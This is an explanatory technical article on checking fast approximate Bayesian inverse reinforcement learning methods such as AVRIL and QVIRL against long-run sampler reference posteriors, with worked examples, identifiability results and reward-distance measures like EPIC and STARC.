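# Reference solutions for validating fast approximate methods of inferring human values

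## What is being inferred, and what counts as a reference solution

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers preferences from behaviour. A program observes the choices of a person, an animal or another program and estimates a reward function, which gives each state or action a number for how much the chooser values it. Researchers studied this kind of problem before it had that name. Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover a controller's cost function from its optimal decisions, and economists took up similar problems in the 1970s to infer utility functions, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

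Much of the work since then aims at imitation. A robot that only has to copy a skilled driver can do well even if its reward function misdescribes the driver's motives. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) makes this point in general terms. A system meant to serve someone's actual preferences can't do well with such an error. According to the essay *What is ambitious value learning?*, imitation can at best match human performance, while a system that optimises an accurate account of what people care about could do better for them than they would have done themselves. Errors in that account directly affect the outcome, so it is very important that the system can distinguish its well-founded estimates from its guesses.

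Bayesian inference can in principle make that distinction, because it produces a probability distribution over reward functions instead of one best guess. Computing the distribution exactly is feasible only on small problems. On large ones researchers use fast approximations, and the resulting uncertainty estimates may be wrong. Researchers can check a fast method by running it on a problem small enough for a slow, nearly exact calculation, and measuring how far its result is from the slow one, which is called the reference solution.

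### The decision problem and the human model

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. For a commuter walking home, the states are street corners, and the actions at each corner are the streets that lead away from it. Transition probabilities describe where each action leads. For example, an action that uses a footbridge has a one in ten chance of returning the commuter to the same corner because the bridge is closed one day in ten. The reward function gives each street a number for how much the commuter likes walking it. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts for 8.1 now. The observer knows all of this except the reward function.

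The link between rewards and choices runs through the optimal Q-value, written Q*(s,a). It is the total discounted reward that the commuter can expect after taking action a in state s and choosing perfectly from then on:

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · E[ max over b of Q*(s′,b) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and E is the average over the states the action might lead to. Computing Q* from R requires solving the whole planning problem.

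Real people do not always take the best street. The standard human model, the Boltzmann rule, makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s,b))

The number β sets how consistent the person is. If one of two streets is better by one unit of Q*, the person takes it 73% of the time when β = 1, 88% of the time when β = 2, and half the time when β = 0. The formula leaves out systematic human biases, which is a serious limitation.

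In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, joined a model of this kind to Bayes' rule. The observer starts with a prior P(R), a distribution over reward functions before seeing anything. For a set of observed choices D, the likelihood P(D | R) is the product of the Boltzmann probabilities of those choices, supposing that R were the true reward. Then

P(R | D) = P(D | R) · P(R) / P(D)

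and the left-hand side is the posterior. The trouble lies in P(D), which averages the likelihood over every possible reward function. For a grid of 64 squares with one unknown reward each, that average is an integral in 64 dimensions. Every evaluation of the likelihood also needs Q*, so the original algorithm has to solve the planning problem at each step, perhaps thousands of times in one run, as Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) note in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

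### Why a correct posterior stays wide

The posterior over reward functions generally does not narrow to a single function as observations accumulate. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) gives the example of a person who places a vase in the centre of a table. The person may want it in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a cup that happens to be there. Further demonstrations can rule out some explanations, but others will still fit the behaviour however much of it is observed.

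*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three causes of unidentifiability for a perfectly optimal agent. First, a constant reward makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any observation. Second, rescaling a reward does not change which action is best. Third, the observed behaviour may be too uninformative to separate two candidate rewards. The Boltzmann rule removes the first cause, because a constant reward would make the person choose at random. It also removes the second if the observer knows β, because doubling the rewards would make the choices more consistent. If β is unknown, only the product of β and the reward can be recovered. The third cause remains, and a short count shows how large a problem it is.

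Suppose there are n states and k actions in each. The reward function then consists of n × k numbers. Unlimited observation reveals every choice probability, but the probabilities in each state add up to one, so each state yields only k − 1 independent facts. That leaves n × k − n × (k − 1) = n numbers free, one for every state. Cao and colleagues prove this for a close relative of the Boltzmann rule, in which the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. Pick any function v that assigns each state a value, and the reward

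f(s,a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s,a) v(s′)

reproduces the observed choice probabilities π exactly, where λ is the weight on the randomness bonus and T holds the transition probabilities. In the commuter's terms, the observer cannot separate a pleasant street from a street that leads somewhere pleasant.

Skalse and Abate show that, under the Boltzmann rule, two reward functions produce the same choice probabilities if and only if they differ only by some combination of two operations. The first, potential shaping, assigns each state an arbitrary number Φ and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward of every step. Along any path these additions cancel, apart from a term fixed by the starting point, so they cannot affect which path is better. The second moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping that action's average reward the same.

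This ambiguity is harmless if the system acts in the environment where it learned, because all the reward functions that fit the observed behaviour rank every course of action identically there. If the transition probabilities change in even one state, that guarantee no longer holds. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, and under the new transitions, reward functions that fit the old behaviour can be 1 apart. The same is true when the discount factor changes, unless actions have no influence on which state comes next. Even a tiny change can have this effect, which is surprising, and discouraging for anyone who hopes to learn values in one environment and use them in another.

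Cao and colleagues show that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to an added constant. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves that such a constant never affects an optimal agent's behaviour in any task. With a single environment, though, a correct posterior stays as wide as the prior in the directions that behaviour cannot reveal. A fast method that returns a narrower posterior in those directions is wrong, however good its best guess. We cannot work out the right width from the true reward alone, which is the main reason to want a reference posterior.

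### Ways of computing the posterior

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) explores the posterior by a random walk. At each step, the algorithm proposes a change to the current reward function and accepts or rejects it based on the ratio of the posterior densities after and before the change. The intractable P(D) cancels in this ratio. If the walk runs long enough, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. But successive samples are correlated, so the effective sample size (the number of independent samples that would be as informative) can be far smaller than the number of steps.

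Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses the gradient of the posterior density to guide its jumps instead of making them blindly. It simulates the path of a ball rolling over a landscape whose valleys are the probable regions. The path can end far from its start and still be likely to pass the acceptance test. HMC fails on some posterior shapes, such as a funnel with a wide mouth and a very narrow neck, where no single step size suits both parts.

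Variational inference turns the problem into optimisation. The researcher picks a simple family of distributions, often normal ones, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters to find the member closest to the posterior. This scales well and is the basis of the newer methods for large reward-inference problems. However, if the family does not contain the true posterior, the result is biased, and more computing time will not remove the error.

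The Laplace approximation takes even less computation. It finds the peak of the posterior, measures the curvature there, and uses a normal distribution centered at the peak, with its width set by the curvature. The result is always symmetric, regardless of the posterior's shape away from the peak.

Ensembles are a non-Bayesian way to estimate uncertainty. The researcher trains the same estimator several times from different random starting points and uses the disagreement between the copies as a measure of uncertainty, but nothing in this procedure ties the amount of disagreement to Bayes' rule. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) includes an ensemble version of a non-Bayesian imitation method among its baselines, to test whether ensembling alone brings comparable benefits.

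Of these methods, only long MCMC or HMC runs normally qualify as a reference, and not every long run does. *posteriordb* (Magnusson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of statistical problems for testing inference software, ranks answers known by formula first, independent samples from the posterior second, and MCMC as a last resort. An MCMC run qualifies only if it supplies at least 10,000 nearly independent draws, with correlation between neighbouring draws below 0.05. R-hat, a statistic that approaches 1 as separately started chains come to agree, must be under 1.01. HMC runs must also be free of divergent transitions, which are numerical breakdowns that indicate regions the sampler could not follow.

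These conditions are demanding, and only 46 of the collection's 147 posteriors have reference draws. Sometimes a change of coordinates makes a hard case easier to sample. One classic model of coaching effects in eight schools has a funnel-shaped posterior, and the curators obtained its reference draws by sampling an equivalent version without the funnel. Reference draws also have sampling error. With 10,000 independent draws, the estimated mean of a parameter has a standard error of one hundredth of that parameter's standard deviation, so a comparison cannot resolve smaller differences.

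### Measuring the gap

Comparisons between an approximate posterior and a reference often use two distances. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, and it has the same units as the quantity being inferred. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event, and it runs from 0 to 1. The two distances can give very different results. For example, if one distribution puts all its probability on 0 and the other puts all of it on 0.01, their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, but their Wasserstein-1 distance is only 0.01.

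The ranking of methods can also change from one posterior to another. Magnusson and colleagues describe a test of two variational methods, Pathfinder and the older ADVI, on 20 posteriors. The simpler form of ADVI had a median Wasserstein-1 distance more than double Pathfinder's on eight of them. But on one model with several separate peaks, ADVI's distance was less than a tenth of Pathfinder's, because the randomness in its optimiser let it escape minor peaks that trapped Pathfinder.

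Researchers can check coverage without a reference posterior. They draw many reward functions from the prior, simulate a person for each, run the inference, and count how often the stated 90% intervals contain the true value. For exact inference, the rate is 90% apart from sampling noise, so poor coverage under these conditions proves that something is wrong. Good coverage doesn't show that a method has learned anything from the data, because a method that ignores the data and always returns the prior also has 90% coverage.

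These measures rely on three standards that are easily confused: the true reward, the exact posterior, and task performance. In a simulation, the researcher knows the true reward and can measure how close the estimate came, but this standard is noisy in any single case because even exact inference misses the truth when data are few. Comparing the estimate with the exact posterior removes this noise and isolates the inference error, the part of the discrepancy due to the approximation. Task performance measures what the system achieves when it acts on its estimate. Brown and colleagues measure it with policy loss, the shortfall in expected reward against the best possible policy. Task performance is the closest of the three to practice but often the least sensitive, because many different posteriors lead to the same action. Bajgar and colleagues use all three standards in their 2026 study,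 along with coverage, which makes it possible to see where they disagree.

Engineers who build large simulations make a related distinction between verification and validation. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) defines verification as determining how accurately a program solves the equations of the mathematical model, and validation as determining how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. Roy's encyclopedia entry *Verification* draws the same distinction in terms of error, which verification measures against the true result of the model and validation measures against observations. A reference posterior is used for verification, because it can show that a fast method solved the stated problem correctly but not whether the Boltzmann rule was the right model to use.

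Two more lessons from that guide apply here. Agreement between two programs does not verify a result, because the programs used for comparison often cannot be verified themselves. The National Research Council also insists that anyone checking a solution must first name the quantity of interest, because accuracy in one quantity does not carry over to another. An estimate of the maximum stress in a structural part can be much more uncertain than an estimate of the average stress. In reward inference, the equivalent of maximum stress is the small probability that the person wants the opposite of what the system is about to do.

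### One choice, made five times

A problem with a single unknown shows how far these measures can diverge, and a spreadsheet is enough to check it. A person chooses option A over option B five times out of five. Let w be the reward of A minus the reward of B, and let P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−w)), which is the Boltzmann rule for two options with β = 1. The prior on w is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The posterior density is then proportional to

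[1/(1 + exp(−w))]⁵ · exp(−w²/8)

The exact answer comes from evaluating this expression on a fine grid of values of w and dividing each result by their sum. The Laplace approximation is centered at the peak, where the slope of the log density is zero. This happens when 5/(1 + exp(w)) = w/4, which gives w = 2.13. The probability of A at the peak is p = 0.894, so the curvature is 5p(1 − p) + 1/4 = 0.725 and the standard deviation is 1/√0.725 = 1.17.

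| Quantity | Exact posterior | Laplace approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of w | 2.45 | 2.13 |
| Standard deviation of w | 1.24 | 1.17 |
| Probability that the next choice is A | 87.8% | 84.7% |
| Probability that w is negative | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Probability that w is above 5 | 3.1% | 0.7% |

The approximation is reasonably accurate in the first three rows but poor in the tails. It overstates the probability that the person really prefers B by a factor of three, and understates the probability of a very strong preference for A by a factor of four. These errors arise because five choices of A are strong evidence against a negative w but barely discriminate between w = 3 and w = 5. The exact posterior is therefore skewed to the right, which a normal distribution cannot match because it is symmetric.

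The summary distances barely reflect the problem. Wasserstein-1 is 0.32, which here is just the difference between the means. Total variation is 0.08, so no event's probability is off by more than eight percentage points, and the threefold error in the left tail amounts to only 2.4 points. The Laplace approximation's central 90% interval runs from 0.20 to 4.06. The exact posterior puts 88% of its probability inside that interval, but 10% above it and only 2% below, where the approximation puts 5% on each side.

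A reference with too few draws would not reveal the error either. Among 100 independent draws from the exact posterior, about one would be negative, compared with three or four from the approximation, and chance could easily produce that difference. With 10,000 draws, the standard error on the 1.1% falls to about a tenth of a percentage point, which is small enough to clearly distinguish the two answers.

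Suppose the true value of w is 2. The Laplace mean is off by 0.13 and the exact mean by 0.45, so the approximation looks like the better method when both are compared with the truth. On a task in which the system must pick an option for the person, the two methods tie, because both lead to A. Only a comparison with the exact posterior shows the approximation's error. Even that comparison would not show whether the person took A five times out of habit. If they did, the exact figure of 1.1% would be the correct result for a model that doesn't describe how the person chose.

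Whether the error matters depends on the decision. Suppose a system acts on its own only when the probability of going against the person's preference is below 2%, and otherwise asks. With the exact posterior it would choose A. With the Laplace approximation it would ask, which takes a little time. Errors in the right tail are more serious. If option A were about to run out and the system had to judge the chance that B would be a very poor substitute, the approximation would put that chance at less than a quarter of its value under the exact posterior.

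## Rewards in small gridworlds: fast methods against long sampling runs

The five-choice example had one unknown, so a fine grid of values gave the exact posterior. A gridworld, a board of squares on which an agent moves one step at a time, can have 64 unknown rewards. Trying ten values for each would make 10⁶⁴ combinations, too many to evaluate, so the reference has to come from sampling. In August 2026, Bajgar and colleagues published the most direct comparison of this kind in reward inference. They ran two fast methods, AVRIL and their own QVIRL, on 100 random gridworlds and compared both with long runs of a sampler called ValueWalk. QVIRL came close to the reference, but AVRIL did not. ValueWalk also makes approximations, so how far this result can be trusted depends partly on how accurate ValueWalk is.

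### Sampling rewards, then sampling values

The oldest sampler for the problem is PolicyWalk, from the 2007 paper by Ramachandran and Amir. It walks through a lattice of reward vectors, at each step proposing a random neighbour of the current vector and either moving there or staying put. Each proposal would normally require solving the planning problem again, but PolicyWalk replans only when the best action changes in some state. Otherwise, the Q-values are a linear function of the rewards, so matrix arithmetic is enough to update them. When the algorithm does replan, it starts from the old plan, which usually needs only a few changes.

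Ramachandran and Amir proved that the number of steps the walk needs to reach the posterior grows roughly with the square of the number of states. The proof assumes a uniform prior and a range of rewards that shrinks as states are added. Limiting the range changes the posterior, because smaller rewards make a person's choices more random at a fixed β. Ramachandran and Amir considered the limit harmless because rescaling the rewards afterwards leaves the best policy unchanged. The proof also doesn't cover the normal priors used in later tests, so those tests have to rely on diagnostics for evidence of convergence.

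ValueWalk avoids planning by running the calculation backwards. In their 2024 paper, Bajgar and colleagues start from the Bellman equation, which splits the value of an action into the reward it brings now and the discounted value of what follows. Rearranged for the reward, it reads

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ p(s′ | s,a) · max over b of Q(s′,b)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. A program that has all the Q-values can evaluate the right-hand side in a single pass. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of going from one state-action pair to the next, supposing that the agent always takes the best action on arrival. The equation then becomes

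R = (I − γP)Q

with I the identity matrix. The sampler can now propose Q-values and read off the rewards.

The prior, however, is a distribution over rewards, and converting it into one over Q-values takes a correction. Consider a single state with one action that leads back to the same state. With γ = 0.9, Q is ten times R, so the probability that the prior puts on rewards between 0 and 1 spreads over Q-values between 0 and 10, and the density of Q is a tenth of the density of R. In many dimensions the determinant of the matrix plays the part of this factor:

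p(Q) = p_R((I − γP)Q) · det(I − γP)

Multiplying the prior density of Q by the likelihood of the observed choices gives the posterior density, up to a constant. HMC samples Q from this posterior, and each sample has a corresponding reward function. When rewards depend only on the state, as in the gridworlds, there are fewer rewards than Q-values. The sampler then uses state values (the best Q-value in each state), so that there is one value for each reward.

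Bajgar and colleagues timed ValueWalk against PolicyWalk and a version of PolicyWalk that uses HMC. They included the HMC version to distinguish the gain due to HMC from the gain due to sampling values. The table gives seconds of computing time per effective sample.

| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| PolicyWalk with HMC | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
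| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |

### AVRIL: one Q estimate for a whole distribution

Even ValueWalk is slow outside small gridworlds. On three simulated control tasks it took between 2 and 19 hours, where AVRIL took one to five minutes. AVRIL comes from Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who wanted a method for hospital records, since no one can let a program experiment on intensive-care patients to learn what treatments do. One neural network outputs a mean and a variance for each reward. A second network outputs a single Q-value for each action, with no uncertainty attached. Training maximises the sum, over the observed steps, of

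log P(a | s, Q) − KL(q ‖ prior) + λ · log q(Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′))

The first term is the log-probability of the observed choice. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the reward distribution q differs from the prior. The last term links the two networks, because it is large when q puts a high density on the reward that the Q estimate implies.

Chan and van der Schaar themselves call this step "theoretically suspect", because a set of Q-values belongs to one reward function and cannot reflect a whole distribution of them. A short calculation shows the consequence. Take a reward about which the demonstrations carry no information, so that the correct posterior is the prior, with variance τ². Training can set both the implied reward and the mean of q to the prior mean, which leaves only the variance σ² of q to choose. The terms that contain it are

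½ log σ² − σ²/(2τ²) − (λ/2) log σ²

and their maximum lies at σ² = (1 − λ)τ². The width of the answer therefore depends on λ, a setting that the researcher picks, and at λ = 1 it shrinks to nothing. If the same reward appears in k tying terms, one for each action in a state, the collapse comes at λ = 1/k.

Bajgar and colleagues ran a version of AVRIL on a 3 × 3 gridworld with five possible moves, one reward per square and a prior standard deviation of 66. At λ = 0.1, it returned essentially the prior. At λ = 0.2, the standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five of the nine squares, while the sampler gave standard deviations between 40 and 64. At λ = 0.5, it was below 0.001 in eight squares. The AVRIL paper gives no guidance on choosing λ.

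This problem could go unnoticed because Chan and van der Schaar did not compare AVRIL with a sampler, a comparison they considered impractical in their environments. They judged the method mainly by how well it predicted clinicians' decisions and how it scored on control tasks. They also mapped its uncertainty on a gridworld, where the standard deviation was larger on squares that the expert seldom visited. That pattern suggests that the relative widths are reasonable, but the map would look the same if all the widths were ten times too small. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) has since adapted the approach to language models, and notes that fitting the Q-values is difficult because they depend on a reward that keeps changing during training.

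### QVIRL: a distribution over Q-values

QVIRL, also tested on driving simulations and video games, replaces the single Q estimate with a multivariate normal distribution over all the Q-values. It includes their covariances because Q-values along a path tend to rise and fall together. The reward distribution then follows from the same backward equation that ValueWalk uses, but two steps have no exact formula.

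The first difficulty is the maximum in the equation, since the largest of several normal variables is not normal. QVIRL uses Charles Clark's 1961 method, which computes the mean and variance of the larger of two actions' Q-values, treats that larger value as normal, and repeats the step with the next action. For two independent Q-values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the larger has a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.83. Bajgar and colleagues also offer a cruder shortcut, max-mean, which keeps the action with the highest mean and ignores the others. In this example it gives a mean of 0, so with γ = 0.9 the reward one step earlier is 0.51 too high. Their main results use Clark's method.

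Averaging the Boltzmann rule over uncertain Q-values also needs an approximation. QVIRL uses a formula that shrinks the gap between two actions' Q-values as the gap becomes more uncertain. Suppose action A's Q-value is one unit higher than action B's on average, and β = 2. If the gap is certain, the probability of choosing A is 88%. If the gap has a variance of 1, the formula gives 79%. Bajgar and colleagues checked the formula against 10,000 random draws in a two-action case and found it reasonably good, though less so when the two Q-values were weakly correlated.

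QVIRL's training objective also differs from that of standard variational inference. The standard objective averages the log-likelihood over the approximate posterior, whereas QVIRL averages the probability of each observed choice and then takes the logarithm, which penalises a wide posterior less. For example, with a flat prior and 100 measurements of one quantity, each with a noise variance of 1, the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.10, but the normal distribution that maximises a QVIRL-style objective has one of 0.33. Choices carry less information than such measurements, so the numbers would differ in reward inference, but the direction is the same. With plenty of data, QVIRL may remain too uncertain, and a test with few data is unlikely to reveal this.

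### The test on 100 boards

Each board in the 2026 test has 8 × 8 squares. The agent can stay put or move in four directions, and with probability 0.1 a random action replaces the chosen one. Each square has its own reward, drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3. Each square becomes an exit, which ends the walk, with probability 0.1, and the 10% of squares with the highest rewards become exits too. A simulated person follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 2 and a discount factor of 0.9, and provides five demonstrations of up to five steps each.

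The methods must therefore infer 64 rewards from at most 25 choices. They are also given the transition probabilities, the true β and the normal prior. The reference for each board is 5,000 draws from ValueWalk. For AVRIL, Bajgar and colleagues chose the λ that brought it closest to the reference on ten separate boards. This gives AVRIL a generous advantage, since a user without a reference could not choose λ this way.

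In the table, the reward scores are averages per square. Returns are scaled so that random movement scores 0 and the best possible policy on each board scores 100. "Mean" policies maximise the expected return under the method's own posterior, and "cautious" policies maximise the average return over the worst 10% of cases. The last two rows evaluate both kinds of policy on the worst 10% of cases under the ValueWalk posterior.

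| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein-1 distance from ValueWalk, rewards | 0 | 0.486 | 1.704 |
| Log density at the true reward | −2.432 | −2.437 | −7.568 |
| True rewards inside the 90% intervals | 0.888 | 0.901 | 0.521 |
| True choice probabilities inside the 90% intervals | 0.910 | 0.913 | 0.727 |
| Total variation distance from ValueWalk, policy | 0 | 0.207 | 0.250 |
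| True return, mean policy | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |
| True return, cautious policy | 75.8 | 66.9 | 36.7 |
| Worst-case return, mean policy | 59.9 | 49.0 | −86.3 |
| Worst-case return, cautious policy | 62.1 | 49.7 | 14.0 |

AVRIL clearly fails, as its 90% intervals miss almost half of the true rewards. Its Wasserstein-1 distance from the reference is 1.70. For comparison, a normal distribution with standard deviation 3 is 2.39 from a single point at its mean. Bajgar and colleagues' plots for individual squares confirm that AVRIL's posteriors are too narrow, with means too close to the prior.

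QVIRL's near-perfect match with the reference on coverage and log density is weak evidence that it learned the right things from the demonstrations. The prior alone would do as well on coverage and would score about −2.52 on log density. With so few choices, the exact posterior can't score much higher, and ValueWalk reaches only −2.43. The returns are much stronger evidence. A mean policy from QVIRL earns 70.8 out of 100, only 4.6 less than one from the reference, and it could not do that without having learned a good deal about where the rewards are.

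AVRIL is 3.5 times as far from the reference as QVIRL in rewards, but only 1.2 times as far in policy. One method earns 70.8 and the other does worse than random movement, but someone who looked only at the policy distances would conclude that they were about equally good.

The policy distance compares the probabilities of individual actions, and it can be the same whether a method spreads probability too evenly or concentrates it too much. Suppose the reference gives the best of five actions a probability of 40% and each of the others 15%. A method that gives every action 20% is at a total variation distance of 0.20, and so is a method that gives the best action 60% and the others 10% each. A planner that takes the most probable action would choose correctly with the second method but would have to pick at random with the first. AVRIL is probably closer to the first, since its value estimates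 on the 3 × 3 board stayed close to zero.

The cautious policies test the posteriors' tails, where normal approximations are weak, as the one-unknown example showed. QVIRL's cautious policy reaches a worst-case return of 49.7, barely above the 49.0 of its mean policy and well below the reference's 62.1. Bajgar and colleagues conclude that QVIRL's tails are less accurate than its means. The gap to the reference is the most important one in the table for a system that relies on its uncertainty to avoid disasters. Caution raises AVRIL's true return by 59 points, but from a very low start. AVRIL's poor scores may be partly due to choosing λ to minimise reward distance instead of maximising return.

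A further experiment tested whether the uncertainty estimates help a program choose which demonstrations to request. The program could request up to 30 more, and it chose the starting squares expected to be most informative about the reward. QVIRL nearly kept up with ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests. To do well on this test, a method needs a posterior that narrows in the right places as data arrive, so the test complements the static comparison, where the data barely move the posterior.

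### Reward distances that ignore equivalent rewards

A raw distance between reward functions also counts differences that cannot be seen in behaviour. For example, a walker at corner X can wait there or go on to corner Y, and from Y walk home. One reward function gives 10 for arriving home and nothing for the other steps. Another gives 9 for the step from X to Y and nothing for arriving. With γ = 0.9, both value setting off at once at 9 and waiting one step first at 8.1. The two functions differ only by potential shaping, so no observer could tell which one the walker has, but the straight-line distance between them is √(9² + 10²), or about 13.5.

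Raw distance can also be misleadingly small. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that a reward function with very small values is almost identical numerically to its negative, although the two rank every pair of policies in opposite orders.

The earliest distance designed to avoid these problems is EPIC, by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It first removes any shaping by replacing each reward with

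R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

where the capital letters are states and actions drawn at random. A potential that raises the reward for entering a state also lowers the rewards for leaving it, and the added terms cancel the two effects. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). This runs from 0, for reward functions that differ only by shaping and positive rescaling, to 1, for exact opposites.

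Gleave and colleagues wanted to avoid judging a reward function only by the behaviour it produces in one environment. In their example, a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and a program learns A, then C, then B. The program will go to A and look perfectly aligned. If A later becomes unreachable, it will choose C, which the user likes least. EPIC would detect the error in advance because it doesn't depend on which transitions are possible. Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small EPIC distance limits the return lost by optimising the wrong reward function:

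loss ≤ 16K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

Here D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward function, and K measures how much more often the optimal policies use any transition than the random draws do. The guarantee is weak in practice. For an 8 × 8 board with five actions and uniform draws, K can be as large as 64² × 5 = 20,480, so with γ = 0.9 the bound can reach about 3.3 million × D × ‖R‖.

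STARC uses the transition probabilities of the actual environment. For some fixed policy, it subtracts the value of the current state from each reward, adds the discounted value of the next state, and averages over the possible next states. The result measures how much better or worse each action is than the policy's usual behaviour. If the walker's policy is to set off at once, going on to Y gets 0 and waiting gets −0.9 under either reward function, so the two become identical. STARC then divides each function by its size and measures the distance between the results. This distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

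Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance bounds the worst-case loss from both above and below, so a large distance guarantees that some policies would perform badly. EPIC has no lower bound. Gleave and colleagues explain that no distance can provide one for arbitrary environments, because if actions have no effect, every policy earns the same return, however wrong the reward function is. STARC suits a test on a board with known transitions, while EPIC is more relevant if the system will later act elsewhere. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC needs reward values for transitions that never occur in training, where learned rewards can be inaccurate. On a board of 64 squares, a researcher can list every transition.

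Such a distance would probably change the 2026 results less than the walker example suggests. Shaping adjusts the reward of a step according to where it leads, and rewards that depend only on the current square allow little of this. Other harmless differences remain, such as whether a square that everyone avoids is worth −4 or −9. AVRIL's poor returns show that some of its errors are harmful, so a STARC comparison would almost certainly still favour QVIRL, though the ratio might not be 3.5.

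EPIC and STARC measure the distance between two individual reward functions, so a test of posteriors would have to pair draws from one posterior with draws from the other and find the pairing with the smallest average distance. The test should also report the raw distance, because EPIC and STARC discard the scale of the rewards. Choices reveal that scale when β is known, and it matters when a system averages over its posterior, because a reward function with large values outweighs an equally probable one with small values.

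### How far to trust the reference

ValueWalk's equations are exact if the program uses a true maximum. But the maximum has a kink wherever two actions tie, which is awkward for a gradient method such as HMC. Bajgar and colleagues therefore replaced it with a softmax average, which gives most of the weight to the best action and some to the others. This average is below the true maximum. If two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0, the average is 0.73 with a softmax sharpness of 1 and 0.99995 with a sharpness of 10. The inferred reward of the preceding step is too high by γ times the gap between the average and the true maximum. QVIRL's max-mean shortcut errs in the same direction, so a reference with a soft maximum would make that shortcut look more accurate than it is.

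The softmax also makes the determinant inexact. With a true maximum, P stays constant as long as the best actions do, so det(I − γP) is the exact correction. With a softmax, the weights in P change with Q, and the formula omits this effect. At a sharpness of 1, it uses weights of 0.73 and 0.27 for the two actions, but the exact derivatives are 0.93 and 0.07. Bajgar and colleagues' proof that ValueWalk samples from the correct reward posterior relies on the exact correction. Both errors are negligible at high sharpness except near ties, so a reference run should be repeated with a sharper softmax to see whether the results change.

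Bajgar and colleagues also remark that leaving out the determinant made no significant difference to their samples, but this may not hold in general. On a board where actions never misfire, the determinant is the product of 1 − γᴸ over all loops in the optimal plan, where L is the number of squares in the loop. With γ = 0.9, a plan to stand still forever on one good square has a factor of 0.1, while a plan that leads every square to an exit has a determinant of 1. Leaving out the determinant would therefore give reward functions that favour standing still ten times too much weight relative to those that favour leaving. The 2026 boards include cases where standing still is best. Computing the determinant of a 64 × 64 matrix takes little time, so there is little reason to omit it from a reference.

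The 2024 paper checks convergence on a 3 × 3 board with 50 demonstration steps and 1,000 draws. R-hat was at most 1.01 for every reward. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, found no significant difference between ValueWalk and PolicyWalk for any of the nine rewards. This is valuable evidence because PolicyWalk samples rewards directly and needs no determinant. But with 1,000 draws, the test can easily miss gaps of up to about four percentage points. It would have missed the left-tail error in the example where one choice is made five times, which was 3.5% instead of 1.1%. The test also compared the rewards one at a time, although the joint posterior on that board has strong correlations and a sharp edge.

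For the 8 × 8 boards, the 2026 paper gives neither R-hat nor an effective sample size. Without the effective sample size, it is unclear how much sampling noise in the reference contributes to QVIRL's distance of 0.486. If the reference consisted of 5,000 independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 3, sampling noise alone would put it about 0.05 away from the true distribution. If the draws were correlated and equivalent to only 500 independent ones, that distance would be 0.17, and with 100 it would be nearly 0.4. QVIRL might then be considerably closer to the exact posterior than the reported distance. Reference draws that met the *posteriordb* standard would resolve this, but they would require longer runs.

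Errors that the reference shares with QVIRL are harder to find because they don't appear in the distance between the two. Both methods use the Boltzmann rule with the β that generated the demonstrations, so the test doesn't show how well they work for people who behave differently. They also share a prior that doesn't quite match the boards. The prior is the same for every square, but the tenth of the squares with the highest rewards always become exits, which leaves the ordinary squares with an average reward of about −1.6 instead of the prior's mean of −1. The methods receive a map of the exits but not the rule for choosing them.

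The published figures are consistent with the optimism that such a prior would cause. Under the ValueWalk posterior, the reference's mean policy has an expected return of 112, but it earns only 75. Random movement has an expected return of 5.4 under the same posterior, but its true return is 0 by definition. Scaling the returns to each board's true rewards may explain part of these gaps. ValueWalk's coverage is also three standard errors below the 90% that exact inference with the right prior would reach on average. Simulation-based calibration, which repeats the inference on many simulated truths, could separate these explanations if the simulated boards followed the assumed prior exactly.

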